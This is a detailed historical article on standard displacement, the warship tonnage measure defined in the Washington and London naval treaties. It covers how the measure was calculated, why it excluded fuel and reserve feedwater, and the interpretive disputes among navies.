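# Standard displacement: the tonnage unit of the Washington and London naval treaties

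## The naval treaties and what they limited

Standard displacement is the weight of a warship complete and stocked for war but without fuel or reserve feedwater, the spare fresh water that a steamship carries for its boilers. Five naval powers agreed on this measure at Washington in 1922 and used it until the end of 1936 to limit the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and the size of any single ship. Each government calculated the figure for its own ships and reported it to the others.

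### Displacement and the long ton

A battleship is too large to put on a scale, so naval architects calculate its weight from the water it displaces. By Archimedes' principle, a floating body displaces its own weight of water. Multiplying the volume of the hull below the waterline by the density of the water therefore gives the weight of the ship and everything aboard. To find that volume, an officer reads the draught (the depth of the hull under water) off marks at the bow, amidships and the stern, averages the readings, and looks up the corresponding volume in tables for that hull. Seawater weighs about 1,025 kilograms per cubic metre and fresh water 1,000, so the same ship floats slightly higher at sea than in a river.

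The treaties use the long ton of 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. A long ton of seawater occupies about 35 cubic feet, so a 35,000-ton battleship displaces about 1.2 million cubic feet of water. Navies that worked in metric tons had to convert, and the treaty texts print both figures, giving 35,000 tons as 35,560 metric tons. In merchant shipping, "tonnage" usually refers to the space inside a hull rather than weight.

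A ship's displacement changes with its load. A battleship that leaves port with full fuel tanks, magazines and storerooms may return thousands of tons lighter. A displacement figure therefore means little without a stated loading condition. Before 1922, different navies used different conditions, so two ships listed at 27,000 tons by different countries did not necessarily weigh the same under the same load.

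### The types of ship

A capital ship is a battleship or a battlecruiser (a faster ship of similar size, usually with thinner armour). The 1922 treaty, printed in full in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), classed any new warship other than an aircraft carrier as a capital ship if it exceeded 10,000 tons or had a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (bore width). An aircraft carrier is a ship that aircraft take off from and land on. A cruiser is a fast, medium-sized ship used for scouting and for attacking or protecting trade. A destroyer is smaller and carries torpedoes and light guns. The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, set the boundary between destroyers and cruisers at 1,850 tons and a 5.1-inch gun. A submarine can operate underwater.

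The treaties used tonnage to limit how much of a type a navy could have and to help decide which type a ship belonged to. A new "cruiser" that came out at 10,500 tons was legally a capital ship.

### Washington, 1922

Earlier attempts to limit navies had produced no figures that the great naval powers accepted for themselves. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 passed resolutions calling limits on military spending desirable. The victors of the First World War set tonnage limits in the Treaty of Versailles, but imposed them only on Germany. Article 190, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, limited Germany's replacement armoured ships to 10,000 tons, light cruisers to 6,000, destroyers to 800 and torpedo boats to 200.

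After the First World War, the victors competed to build warships. The United States was completing its 1916 programme, Japan had begun a fleet of eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers, and Britain was planning ships larger than any the other two had afloat. Many people feared a repeat of the Anglo-German naval race before 1914, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. All three governments also faced pressure at home to spend less.

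The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 with a detailed plan. All three powers would abandon their capital-ship programmes, scrap older ships as well, and lay down no new capital ships for at least ten years. Delegates of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty along these lines on 6 February 1922, and it came into force on 17 August 1923. Its limits, in long tons of standard displacement, were these:

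| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | Other warships |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, total | 525,000 | 135,000 | none |
| British Empire, total | 525,000 | 135,000 | none |
| Japan, total | 315,000 | 81,000 | none |
| France, total | 175,000 | 60,000 | none |
| Italy, total | 175,000 | 60,000 | none |
| Largest single ship | 35,000 | 27,000 (each party could build two of up to 33,000) | 10,000 |
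| Largest gun | 16 inches | 8 inches | 8 inches |

The capital-ship totals are whole multiples of the 35,000-ton limit for a single ship. They allow enough tonnage for fifteen ships of that size each for the United States and Britain, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese totals are in the ratio 5:5:3, which Japan later refused to renew.

Strictly, these totals applied to replacement tonnage. The treaty also named the existing ships that each power could keep. After the immediate scrapping and building, Britain's ships still came to 558,950 tons, and the fleet would shrink to 525,000 tons only as new ships replaced old ones. With a few exceptions, the parties agreed not to lay down replacements until November 1931.

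The last column of the table was the most disputed. Hughes had also proposed limits on the total tonnage of smaller types: 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan, with 90,000, 90,000 and 54,000 tons of submarines, respectively. Britain and France rejected the cruiser figures, and France rejected tight limits on submarines. The conference settled for a limit on the size of each ship, so a navy could build as many 10,000-ton cruisers as it could pay for, and several navies soon began building them.

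### Geneva, London and the end of the system

In his *Special Message to Congress on Naval Armament Limitation Negotiations* of 10 February 1927, President Calvin Coolidge proposed a further agreement on "the classes of vessels not covered by" the Washington treaty (Coolidge, 1927). TIME reported that France and Italy refused to attend, which left the United States, Britain and Japan to meet at Geneva from 20 June to 4 August. The Americans wanted fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns, while the British, who had long sea routes to patrol, wanted more and smaller ones with 6-inch guns. The conference produced no treaty, and American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* attributes the deadlock to this difference. Hall's (1982) Oxford thesis on the period's naval negotiations places the low point of Anglo-American relations in the aftermath of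 the conference.

The five powers that had signed the Washington treaty signed a second treaty in London on 22 April 1930. They put off new capital ships until after 1936, apart from some that France and Italy were already entitled to build, and the three largest navies agreed to dispose of nine old ones between them. They also limited submarines to 2,000 tons each, but allowed each party three larger boats. The treaty's third part finally limited the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, but it bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan, not France or Italy.

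Both treaties could lapse on 31 December 1936, the Washington treaty only if a party gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, its ambassador in Washington explained that Tokyo wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". At the next London conference Japan proposed a common upper limit for all navies, and left when the others would not negotiate on that basis. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936), the head of the American delegation told a Senate committee that equal tonnage would have made Japan the stronger power, because Japan, Britain and the United States differed so much in what they had to defend. He added that only Britain and the United States, of the powers at the conference, were still willing to renew the old totals and ratios, so Japan was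 not alone in rejecting them.

Only the United States, France and the British Empire signed the treaty of 25 March 1936, which set no fleet totals. As NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* shows, they kept the 35,000-ton limit for capital ships, lowered the limit for carriers to 23,000 tons, and agreed to lay down no cruisers above 8,000 tons before 1943. They meant the treaty to run until the end of 1942, but a party at war could suspend its obligations, and the war that began in Europe in September 1939 ended naval limitation in practice.

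### Why a number, and why weight

Hughes argued for a numerical limit because each country's naval programme prompted its rivals to build more. In the speech that opened the conference, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), he said that if present building went ahead, "other ships will inevitably be built to rival them", and so on for as long as anyone could pay. No government would stop alone. To stop together, each needed a way to check that its sacrifice was in proportion to the others', even though the ships were at every stage from drawings to sea trials. The American plan measured these sacrifices in tons. Britain was to give up 583,375 tons of ships built, building or planned, and Japan 448,928. The United States offered to give up its older battleships and fifteen new ones on which it had already spent over $330 million.

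Other measures were available, but each had a weakness. A limit on the number of ships would have encouraged every navy to build the largest ships it could. The Hague conference of 1899 had hoped that governments might study limits on "war budgets", but shipbuilding costs differed between countries, and governments could move spending from one heading to another. Guns are easy to count, but counting them leaves out armour and speed.

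Weight was a better basis for limits. It is a physical property that does not depend on anyone's accounts, and every navy's designers already calculated it, since a ship that is too heavy floats too deep. A weight limit also restricts what a ship can carry, because guns, armour, engines and hull all count towards the same total. A designer who wants thicker armour must usually save weight elsewhere. The Washington negotiators relied on this when they dealt with old battleships, allowing owners to add underwater bulges against torpedoes and deck armour against bombs, up to 3,000 tons per ship.

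A ship's cost also rises loosely with its weight, because larger ships need more steel and labour. A treaty that limited tonnage could therefore be expected to limit budgets too. The 1936 signatories made this connection explicit when they agreed to discuss, in 1940, whether smaller displacements or guns might reduce the cost of capital ships.

Tonnage does not by itself measure fighting power. Hughes cautiously cited naval experts' advice that capital-ship tonnage "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies", but he gave no calculation in the speech to support it. The head of Japan's delegation, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the plan in principle but wanted changes "with regard to tonnage as a measure of naval strength", in the words of The Spectator (1921). Two ships of equal weight can differ widely in age, speed, protection and the skill of their designers. The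 negotiators plainly did not trust weight alone, since they also limited gun calibre and fixed the age at which a navy could replace a ship. The American plan proposed no limit on aircraft, on the ground that a country could readily adapt some commercial machines for naval use.

A proxy of this kind can still work if everyone applies it in the same way. The Washington treaty gave all five powers one definition and required each to send the others the standard displacement of every new capital ship and carrier, when it laid the keel and again on completion. The London treaties extended this duty to smaller ships. But the government that owned the ship supplied the figure, and it stood to gain from a low one. Anyone with access to the hull could establish the ship's actual displacement, but none of the three treaties gave the other parties a right to come aboard and check.

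## Why standard displacement left out fuel and reserve feedwater

When the Washington conference opened, Britain and the United States each published displacements for a partly loaded ship, but they left out different parts of the load. The main difference was fuel. A battleship could carry several thousand tons of it, so two correct figures for the same ship could differ widely.

### Legend tons and normal tons

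The American figure was normal displacement. The Navy Department's *Ships' Data, U.S. Naval Vessels* (1924) defines it as the displacement of a ship fully equipped and ready for sea, with all its ammunition but only two-thirds of its stores and fuel. Some later writers also count only part of the ammunition. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), for instance, lists ammunition with fuel, water and provisions among the loads that a treaty might have counted in part.

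British designers used legend displacement, named after the "legend", the summary of weights and dimensions that went with a design to the Board of Admiralty. It included only a set part of the fuel the ship could hold. The size of that part can be roughly inferred from Hansard's *Washington Standard Tonnage*, in which the First Lord of the Admiralty gave Parliament the tonnage of several ships on both the old British basis and the treaty basis:

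| | Old British figure | Standard displacement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battleship *Nelson* | 34,600 | 33,500 | 1,100 |
| Cruiser *Suffolk* | 11,200 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
| *Hawkins*-class cruisers, as designed in 1915 | 9,750 | about 9,000 | about 750 |

If fuel and reserve feedwater explain the whole difference between the two measures, the old British figure included about as much of them for the cruiser *Suffolk* as for the battleship *Nelson*, which weighed three times as much. The difference was 12 per cent of *Suffolk*'s standard displacement and 3 per cent of *Nelson*'s, so no single percentage would convert one measure into the other for every type of ship.

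The mismatch became public on 15 December 1921, when Hughes announced that Britain could build two new battleships. According to a press cable in Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, he gave the maximum size of each as 35,000 "legend" tons, or 37,000 tons by American calculation, a difference of nearly 6 per cent for the same ship.

The gap was larger across a whole fleet. Hughes put the twenty capital ships that Britain would eventually keep at 582,050 tons. The final treaty, reproduced in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists the same twenty at 558,950 tons, although Britain had given up nothing in between. The American total was 525,850 tons both times, so Hughes had most likely used American reckoning for every ship, while the treaty used British reckoning for the British ones.

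The naval experts' committee soon afterwards agreed on a common unit, "a standard ton for the replacement programme", according to a cable from Washington dated 4 January 1922 in the Evening Post's *Technical Problems* (1922). The treaty that the delegates signed a month later limited each of the two British ships to 35,000 tons of standard displacement.

This kept Hughes's number but changed what it measured. *Nelson*'s figures suggest that a battleship of 35,000 standard tons would have displaced about 36,100 legend tons, or about 38,100 tons by American calculation. The February limit was therefore about 1,100 legend tons higher than the December one. The fleet totals changed in the same way. Hughes had announced 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain on the American basis, and the treaty gave them 525,000 standard tons. By this rough conversion, fifteen new battleships at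 the limit would have totaled about 46,500 tons more in American terms than he had announced. Britain did not use the extra allowance in *Nelson*, which displaced 34,600 legend tons and would have met the December limit too.

### The definition, clause by clause

The treaty defines standard displacement in a single sentence. These are its working parts, in order:

| Words of the treaty | Effect |
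|---|---|
| "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea" | The ship is finished, with its machinery installed and its whole crew aboard. |
| "all armament and ammunition" | Guns count, and so do the shells and torpedoes for them. |
| "provisions and fresh water for crew" | Food, drinking water and washing water count. |
| "miscellaneous stores and implements of every description" | A general phrase covers tools, spare parts, rope, paint and the like. |
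| "intended to be carried in war" | The wartime load counts, even if the ship carries less in peacetime. |
| "without fuel or reserve feed water on board" | These are the only two things left out. |

Most of the definition lists what to include. Its drafters seem to have wanted to stop governments from understating a ship's displacement by leaving out some of its ammunition or stores. But the phrase "intended to be carried in war" lets each government decide what its ships are meant to carry, and navies later argued over items such as ammunition and the weight of the crew.

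Compared with American normal displacement, the new unit counted less fuel but more stores. Leaving feedwater aside, the two are related as follows:

normal displacement = standard displacement + two-thirds of the fuel − one-third of the stores

For a hypothetical ship carrying 4,500 tons of fuel and 900 tons of stores, normal displacement, the American measure, would be 2,700 tons higher than standard displacement. It would include 3,000 tons of fuel that standard displacement left out, but 300 fewer tons of stores.

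Reserve feedwater belongs with fuel because a ship uses up both as it steams. The boilers turn fresh water into steam, which drives the engines, and a condenser turns it back into water for the boilers. Some escapes through leaks and valves on every circuit, and the crew replaces it from reserve tanks, so a longer voyage needs a larger reserve. The exclusion is limited to "reserve" feedwater, so on a plain reading the water already in the boilers and pipes counts toward standard displacement as part of a working engine.

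No warship goes to sea in the standard condition, because it would have no fuel. A ship's standard displacement is therefore always lower than its weight on leaving port, often by a fifth or more in a cruiser built for long voyages. Naval Gazing still calls the unit a useful compromise.

### The argument from range

The treaty does not explain why its definition leaves out fuel. Naval Gazing attributes the idea to the American delegates, who objected to any measure that counted a fraction of the fuel. American ships had to be able to cross the Pacific, so they needed much more range than, for example, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If the limit had included fuel, an American ship would have had to give up guns, armour or speed to carry the extra fuel, and would have been weaker than an Italian ship of the same treaty tonnage.

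Counting fuel toward the limit would have penalised long-range ships. Suppose two cruisers must each come in at 10,000 tons. One is for the Pacific and carries 3,000 tons of oil when full, and the other is for the Mediterranean and carries 1,200. Hull, machinery, crew and stores take up 6,800 tons in the Pacific ship, which needs bigger tanks and a longer hull to hold them, and 6,500 in the Mediterranean ship. The rest can go into guns, ammunition and armour. If fuel counted, the Pacific ship would have only 200 tons left for these, while the Mediterranean ship would have 2,300. Leaving fuel out gives them 3,200 and 3,500.

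| Tons | Long-range cruiser | Short-range cruiser |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel when full | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Hull, machinery, crew and stores | 6,800 | 6,500 |
| Left for guns, ammunition and armour if the limit counts two-thirds of the fuel | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| Left for guns, ammunition and armour if the limit counts no fuel | 3,200 | 3,500 |

If displacement includes two-thirds of the fuel, as the American normal figure did, the Mediterranean cruiser can carry more than twice the weight of guns and armour that the other cruiser can, an advantage of 1,500 tons. Excluding fuel from displacement reduces that advantage to 300 tons.

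The 300 tons remain because the treaty exempts the oil but counts in full the steel that encloses it, and the long-range cruiser's extra 1,800 tons of oil fill about 2,000 cubic metres. The extra oil also puts the ship at a disadvantage in service that the tonnage figure does not show. With full tanks, the long-range cruiser weighs 13,000 tons and the other 11,200. At the start of a voyage, the heavier ship sits deeper in the water, which puts more of its side armour below the surface, and it needs more power to reach the same speed. Naval Gazing accepts this point, and claims only that standard displacement made the contest between the American and the Italian ship "much more even".

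The American navy worried about range before the conference. Norman Friedman's book *British Cruisers*, quoted in the discussion thread *AHC/WI*, describes a conversation in Washington in January 1920 between the American admiral Mayo and a British officer, Dreyer. Mayo thought that cruisers smaller than the ships of about 10,000 tons his navy then wanted could not carry enough fuel to be of much use in the Pacific. That year the General Board, which drew up the American building programme, recommended thirty of these larger ships, with 8-inch guns.

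Article XIX of the treaty made range matter even more. In it, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to build no new bases or fortifications in much of the Pacific. The American restrictions covered the Philippines and Guam but not Hawaii. An American fleet sailing from Honolulu to Manila would travel nearly 5,000 nautical miles and could not count on a well-equipped base when it arrived. According to Naval Gazing, Japan accepted its lower tonnage ratio in exchange for this article.

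None of this proves that the delegates left fuel out because of range. Naval Gazing cites no conference document for the argument, and Mayo was discussing what size of cruiser to build, not how to measure one. If the American delegates made the case on the record, it should appear in the minutes of the Committee on Limitation of Armament or in the delegation's own report, both of which the U.S. Naval War College (1921) published in its series on international law. In *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments*, New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), told his government that no new capital ship was to exceed 35,000 tons, but did not say there what the ship would have aboard.

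A simpler explanation, which may also be true, is that leaving out fuel resolved a disagreement between the British and the Americans. By mid-December they had different figures for the same ship, mainly because of fuel, and leaving it out meant that neither side had to adopt the other's measure. Protecting long-range ships did not strictly require leaving out all fuel. Counting a fixed amount for every cruiser, say 1,000 tons, would also have left designers free to add more, and the British figure already worked somewhat like that. But the experts would then have had to agree on an amount for each type of ship. Zero was easier to agree on and would not need revising as engines became more efficient.

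### Ships already afloat

The new unit applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Under the treaty, ships already in service kept "their present ratings of displacement tonnage", which followed whatever system their own navy used. The lists of ships that each power could keep therefore mix several units. The American *Maryland* is listed at 32,600 tons and the British *Hood* at 41,200, but the difference between the two figures is not meaningful.

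Mixing measures made the British fleet look slightly smaller relative to the American one. In December, Hughes had put the British fleet 56,200 tons above the American one and called the excess fair because many of the British ships were older. In the treaty's lists, the excess is 33,100 tons. Most of that reduction comes from rating British ships by a measure that counted less fuel.

France and Italy gave their figures in metric tons, which counted under the treaty as their equivalent in long tons. France's ten ships, listed at 221,170 metric tons, therefore counted as about 217,700 long tons.

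Keeping the old ratings was practical because the governments had negotiated over named ships at known tonnages, and recalculating all seventy would have given each government an opening to renegotiate. It also did little harm at first, since the old capital ships were due to leave service on a fixed timetable that went by name rather than by weight.

The rule did, however, make published tonnages harder to compare. In March 1929 Sir Cyril Cobb, a member of Parliament, asked whether the Admiralty would give standard displacement for every vessel in the Navy List, its official register, so that readers could compare them with foreign ships. He pointed out that this would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of pre-war ships in all navies. The Admiralty answered that the method would work for any type of ship, but that because of the treaty's rule the Navy List showed standard displacement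 only for ships completed since 1922 (Hansard, 1929). Totals of British cruiser tonnage taken from the list therefore combined two different units.

An old rating could also be out of date. The Navy List gave the *Hawkins*-class cruisers as 9,750 tons, their design figure from 1915. Leaving out the fuel should have brought them down to about 9,000. But by the time the First Lord answered the question about them, the navy had modified and added to the ships so much that their standard displacements ran from 9,770 tons for *Effingham* to 9,996 for *Vindictive*. *Effingham*'s old figure was within 20 tons of the new one only because the weight added to the ship nearly equalled the fuel left out. *Vindictive* was four tons below the treaty's limit for a cruiser. On the old basis, with some 750 tons of fuel and feedwater included, it would have come to about 10,750 tons.

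Article 6 of the London treaty of 1930 ended the exception by rating every fighting ship at its standard displacement, regardless of when it was built. Old and new cruisers now counted against the same tonnage allowance, as did old and new destroyers. If the old ratings had stayed, a navy with many pre-war cruisers would have used part of its allowance on fuel that was not counted for its newer ships.

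### Submarines in 1930, and the text of 1936

The Washington treaty had no separate definition of standard displacement for submarines. The London treaty needed one for its submarine limits, because a submarine has two displacements. On the surface, its main ballast tanks are empty. To dive, the crew floods them with seawater, which considerably increases the boat's displacement.

Article 6 used the lighter condition, defining a submarine's standard displacement as its displacement on the surface, complete, manned and stored for war. The wording was much the same as for other ships, with two changes. It left out water in any part of the structure that is not watertight, such as the light outer casing, which fills and drains freely as the boat dives and surfaces. It also left out more liquids than the definition for other ships did: fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water, and ballast water of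 any kind.

The rule for submarines was more lenient than the rule for surface ships. Submarines could leave out drinking water and lubricating oil, which surface ships had to count. A submarine's standard displacement was also slightly less than its actual weight on the surface with empty fuel tanks, because some seawater always stays in the main ballast tanks after the crew blows them out with compressed air. A submarine and a destroyer of 2,000 standard tons each therefore differed slightly in weight, although the treaty used the same name for both measures. This mattered little in practice because the treaty gave submarines their own tonnage allowance.

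The 1930 treaty defined standard displacement for surface ships by referring to the Washington treaty, which had only nine months left to run when the second London conference ended in March 1936. The new treaty therefore gave the definitions for surface ships and submarines in full in its first article. It repeated the 1922 wording for surface ships almost exactly, with "surface vessel" in place of "ship", and kept the long ton and the separate rule for submarines.

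## How a ship's standard displacement was calculated, and what the definition left open

A navy calculated a ship's standard displacement twice. Before building began, designers added up the weights of everything on the drawings. Once the ship was afloat, officers read its draught and worked back from that to the standard displacement. For both calculations, the treaty listed the kinds of weight to include but not the quantities, such as the number of shells per gun, the weight per sailor or the number of days' food.

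### Adding up the weights

The designer first calculates the weight of the steel. A plate one inch thick weighs about 40.8 pounds per square foot, so an armoured deck 4 inches thick and 20,000 square feet in area weighs about 1,460 tons. The designer calculates the weight of every other deck, bulkhead and frame the same way. Before detailed drawings exist, the designer estimates the hull weight by scaling from similar ships already built. Engine builders supply the weight of the machinery, and the navy's ordnance department supplies the weight of the guns and turrets.

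The designer then calculates the load. Ammunition weight is the number of guns times the rounds per gun times the weight of a round. Crew weight is the number of men times an allowance for each man and his belongings. The load also includes provisions, drinking and washing water, spare parts and general stores. The designer lists fuel and reserve feedwater too, because they affect how deep the ship will float in service, but leaves them out of the treaty total.

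The weights of a ship's parts depend on one another. Thicker armour makes the ship heavier, and a heavier ship needs a larger hull to float at the same depth and more power to reach the same speed. The larger hull and engines then add more weight, so the designer repeats the calculation several times until the total barely changes.

The last item is a margin for error, since thousands of small estimates never come out exactly right. A ship that came out a few hundred tons heavy was slower and sat lower than planned, and after 1922 it could also break a treaty. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* describes the British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* as the first whose designers had to get as close as they could to a hard displacement limit without exceeding it. Too large a margin wasted tonnage that could have gone into armour. According to a press report in Utah Digital Newspapers, eight American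 cruisers each came out about 1,000 tons light because the margin was excessive.

### The weights of *Bismarck*

A full list of weights is available for the German battleship *Bismarck*, completed in 1940. Germany never signed the Washington treaty, but it had agreed with Britain to keep to the same 35,000-ton limit, and it falsely announced *Bismarck* at that figure. Her standard displacement is calculated in the same way as any other treaty ship's. *Bismarck Weights*, on a website about the ship, gives the items in metric tonnes; the table groups some of them.

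| Item | Metric tonnes |
|---|---|
| Hull structure and fittings | 11,902 |
| Armour, except on the turrets | 17,484 |
| Main and auxiliary machinery, dry | 4,445 |
| Guns, turrets and turret armour | 6,342 |
| Aircraft catapult and underwater defence gear | 77 |
| **Empty ship** | **40,250** |
| Oil, water and other fluids inside the machinery and fittings | 355 |
| Crew, provisions, instruments and similar equipment | 1,023 |
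| Ammunition | 1,490 |
| Other equipment, including the aircraft | 195 |
| Drinking and washing water | 665 |
| **Standard displacement** | **43,978** |

The list is detailed enough to include the work of the painters' shop, at 180 tonnes. Armour, including that on the turrets, makes up 43 per cent of the standard displacement. The load added to the empty ship to bring it to the standard condition is 3,728 tonnes, or 8.5 per cent. Good-faith disagreements between governments about rounds, rations or the weight of a sailor could affect only that 8.5 per cent.

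The ship was much heavier with its fuel, lubricating oil and reserve feedwater aboard. The trial figure below is an estimate based on half of these liquids being aboard, because navies usually ran speed trials with part of the fuel.

| Condition | Metric tonnes | Long tons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 40,250 | 39,600 |
| Standard | 43,978 | 43,300 |
| Trial, with half the fuel, oil and feedwater | about 47,900 | about 47,100 |
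| Fully equipped | 51,760 | 50,900 |
| Maximum, with extra fuel and washing water | 53,486 | 52,600 |

The maximum is 22 per cent above the standard figure.

Even this careful list departs from the treaty's wording in one place, by omitting 275 tonnes of lubricating oil, which surface ships, unlike submarines, had to count. On a strict reading, *Bismarck*'s standard displacement was therefore about 44,250 tonnes.

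The treaty also did not specify whether "fuel" included petrol for aircraft. The list counts *Bismarck*'s petrol as fuel, which is consistent with the treaty's wording, but the ship carried only 34 tonnes of it. The American carrier *Lexington* had room for 350 tons or more, enough to matter if another government had argued that "fuel" meant only fuel for the ship's own engines.

### Checking the finished ship

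After finding a completed ship's displacement from its draught marks, officers correct the figure for whatever is aboard on the day:

standard displacement = displacement from the draughts − fuel − reserve feedwater − other things that do not belong to the ship + things that belong to it but are not yet aboard

Suppose the draughts of a new battleship correspond to a displacement of 36,200 tons. Soundings of the tanks show 2,400 tons of fuel and 200 tons of reserve feedwater. The builders have left 100 tons of staging and tools aboard, and 500 tons of ammunition has yet to be loaded. The standard displacement is 36,200 − 2,400 − 200 − 100 + 500, or 34,000 tons.

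The accuracy depends partly on how much weight it takes to sink the ship by an inch. Naval Gazing reports that 2,870 tons of water increased *Nelson*'s draught by 23 inches, which is about 125 tons per inch. This figure is consistent with the ship's shape. Each extra inch of draught displaces an inch-thick layer of water with the area of the hull at the waterline, and 125 tons of seawater an inch thick covers about 52,500 square feet. That is 70 per cent of a rectangle with *Nelson*'s length and breadth, which is reasonable for a hull that tapers at both ends.

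An error of one inch in the average draught would therefore cause an error of 125 tons in *Nelson*'s displacement, less than half of one per cent. The density of the water matters more. If the hypothetical battleship lay in brackish harbour water of 1,015 kilograms per cubic metre, and the officers assumed seawater of 1,025, they would overstate its displacement by about 350 tons. They could avoid this by testing a bucket of harbour water. Errors in sounding the tanks add somewhat more, but a competent navy could determine its own ship's weight to within about one per cent.

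### The Admiralty's answers in 1931

Measurement was not much of an obstacle, then. The larger uncertainty lay in what a ship had to have aboard when its navy called it "complete, fully manned" and ready for war. On 29 January 1931, nine years after the treaty, Commander Bellairs, a member of Parliament, put four questions about this to the First Lord of the Admiralty. Hansard (1931) prints the replies:

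| Subject | British practice | What the Admiralty knew of other navies |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | Manned for war, at 320 pounds for each man and his belongings | No reason to think others disagreed about war service; their weight per man "not known" |
| Ammunition | The usual standard number of rounds for each type of gun, with magazines designed to hold that number | Neither the number of rounds nor the weight of a round known |
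| Provisions and fresh water | Enough for a period that experience had shown to be sufficient, varying slightly by type of ship | Period not known |
| Miscellaneous stores | The full war equipment | No reason to think others left any out |

Bellairs had also asked whether the treaty required full magazines. The Admiralty avoided the question by describing what British ships carried. British magazines were built to hold the standard outfit, so a ship carrying that outfit had full magazines whether or not the treaty required them.

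The Admiralty's ignorance mattered less than it might seem. *Nelson* had a crew of about 1,310, and an allowance of 320 pounds per man came to just under 190 tons. A navy that allowed only 240 pounds per man would have reported the same ship as 47 tons lighter. A month's provisions for this crew, at 5 pounds of food per man per day, weighed about 90 tons.

Ammunition and water had more effect. Carrying a fifth fewer rounds would have reduced *Bismarck*'s standard displacement by about 300 tons, and halving the washing water would have reduced it by about 250. If a navy chose the low value for all four, a large battleship might be some 700 tons lighter on paper, or about 2 per cent. In practice, some of the values would probably have been higher, which would have cancelled part of the difference.

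The proportions were similar for a treaty cruiser, but the consequences were slightly greater. The British cruiser *Vindictive* was four tons below the 10,000-ton limit, so counting about 15 more pounds per man would have put it over. Its exact position relative to the limit depended on a convention the Admiralty had chosen for itself.

The governments could have settled these points by sharing their assumptions. They never added the missing quantities to the treaty text, and an annex to the 1947 peace treaty with Italy, held by the National Library of New Zealand, still used the old wording.

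### Water in *Nelson* and *Rodney*

Britain's most valuable interpretation concerned the water used for torpedo protection, which the treaty did not mention. *Nelson* and *Rodney* had a layer of compartments inside the hull to absorb the explosion of a torpedo. The outer compartments were empty, and the inner ones were meant to hold water, which spreads the force of an explosion over a wider area. Filling the inner ones took 2,870 tons of water.

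The British argued that this water was not part of the ship's standard load and so did not count towards the treaty displacement. Naval Gazing reports this argument in a note without citing a document. It adds that the British tried to conceal it from the other powers, but that most of them noticed.

The British view has some merit. Water in a protective compartment is not equipment or stores in the ordinary sense, or fresh water for the crew. The crew could let it in or pump it out, and they had a reason to leave it out in peacetime because it slowed the ship by about a third of a knot.

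But the water should probably have counted, because the definition describes a ship equipped for war, and in war the protection needed the water. Neither of the two exclusions covers it, since it was neither fuel nor a reserve for the boilers. The later rule for submarines also weakens the British case. It expressly excluded "ballast water of any kind", and there would have been less reason to do so if water let into a hull was already outside the definition. The treaties of 1930 and 1936 contain no such exclusion for surface ships.

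Counting the water would have added 2,870 tons to *Nelson*'s standard displacement, or 8 per cent of the 35,000-ton limit. The total would have risen from the 33,500 tons that the First Lord gave Parliament to about 36,370, which was 1,370 tons over the limit. Had the designers expected to count the water, they would have had to take 1,370 tons out of the armour, guns or machinery, or protect the ship from torpedoes in some other way.

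### Ammunition held in reserve

A navy can leave out ammunition in a similar way. If a ship has space for 200 rounds per gun but its navy describes 100 as the normal outfit, the treaty figure can exclude the weight of the other 100, though it still includes the structure that holds them.

There is little evidence that the United States did this in its cruisers. In a comment below Naval Gazing's article on the Washington treaty, a reader says that the American navy reclassified half the ammunition storage in one class of cruiser as "emergency reserves". The reader names neither the class nor a source. The blog's author did not dispute the claim, and in a later reply mentioned that navies had space for war-reserve ammunition, which they would fill as soon as fighting began.

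A cruiser with ten 8-inch guns and room for 150 rounds per gun, each with a 260-pound shell and about 90 pounds of propellant, could carry about 235 tons of ammunition. Leaving out half would save about 120 tons, a little over one per cent of a treaty cruiser's displacement.

American battleship designers used the same method in late 1935, in the studies that led to the *North Carolina* class. They provided stowage for 100 shells per main gun plus an extra 100 rounds, and apparently left the extra rounds out of the 35,000-ton calculation. It is unclear from accounts of the design whether the extra 100 were for the whole ship or for each gun. At about 1,500 pounds per 14-inch shell, the omitted shells would have weighed 67 tons if they were for the whole ship, or about 800 tons if they were for each gun on a twelve-gun ship, excluding propellant.

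This reading is hard to reconcile with the definition, which counts all the ammunition a ship is meant to carry in war. That includes any rounds a navy would load when war broke out, whatever it calls them in peacetime. The reading works only if the navy expects to fight with the smaller outfit and regards the spare space as a convenience. Foreign governments could not tell whether this was so, because it depended on war plans and loading orders.

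### 3,000 tons for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

The American navy's boldest reading of the treaty concerned the displacement limit itself. The treaty would have required the navy to scrap *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two battlecruisers under construction. Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, had proposed an exception for two carriers of up to 33,000 tons each, which let the navy convert the ships instead. The designers then found that each ship would displace nearly 36,000 tons.

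The United States justified the extra 3,000 tons under the clause that let navies add that much in bulges and deck armour to an old ship. In the treaty text held by the National Library of New Zealand, the clause covers the reconstruction of "retained capital ships or aircraft-carriers" and describes them as "existing tonnage". Naval Gazing explains that the United States took this allowance to cover the converted carriers as well, and listed them at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for most of their careers.

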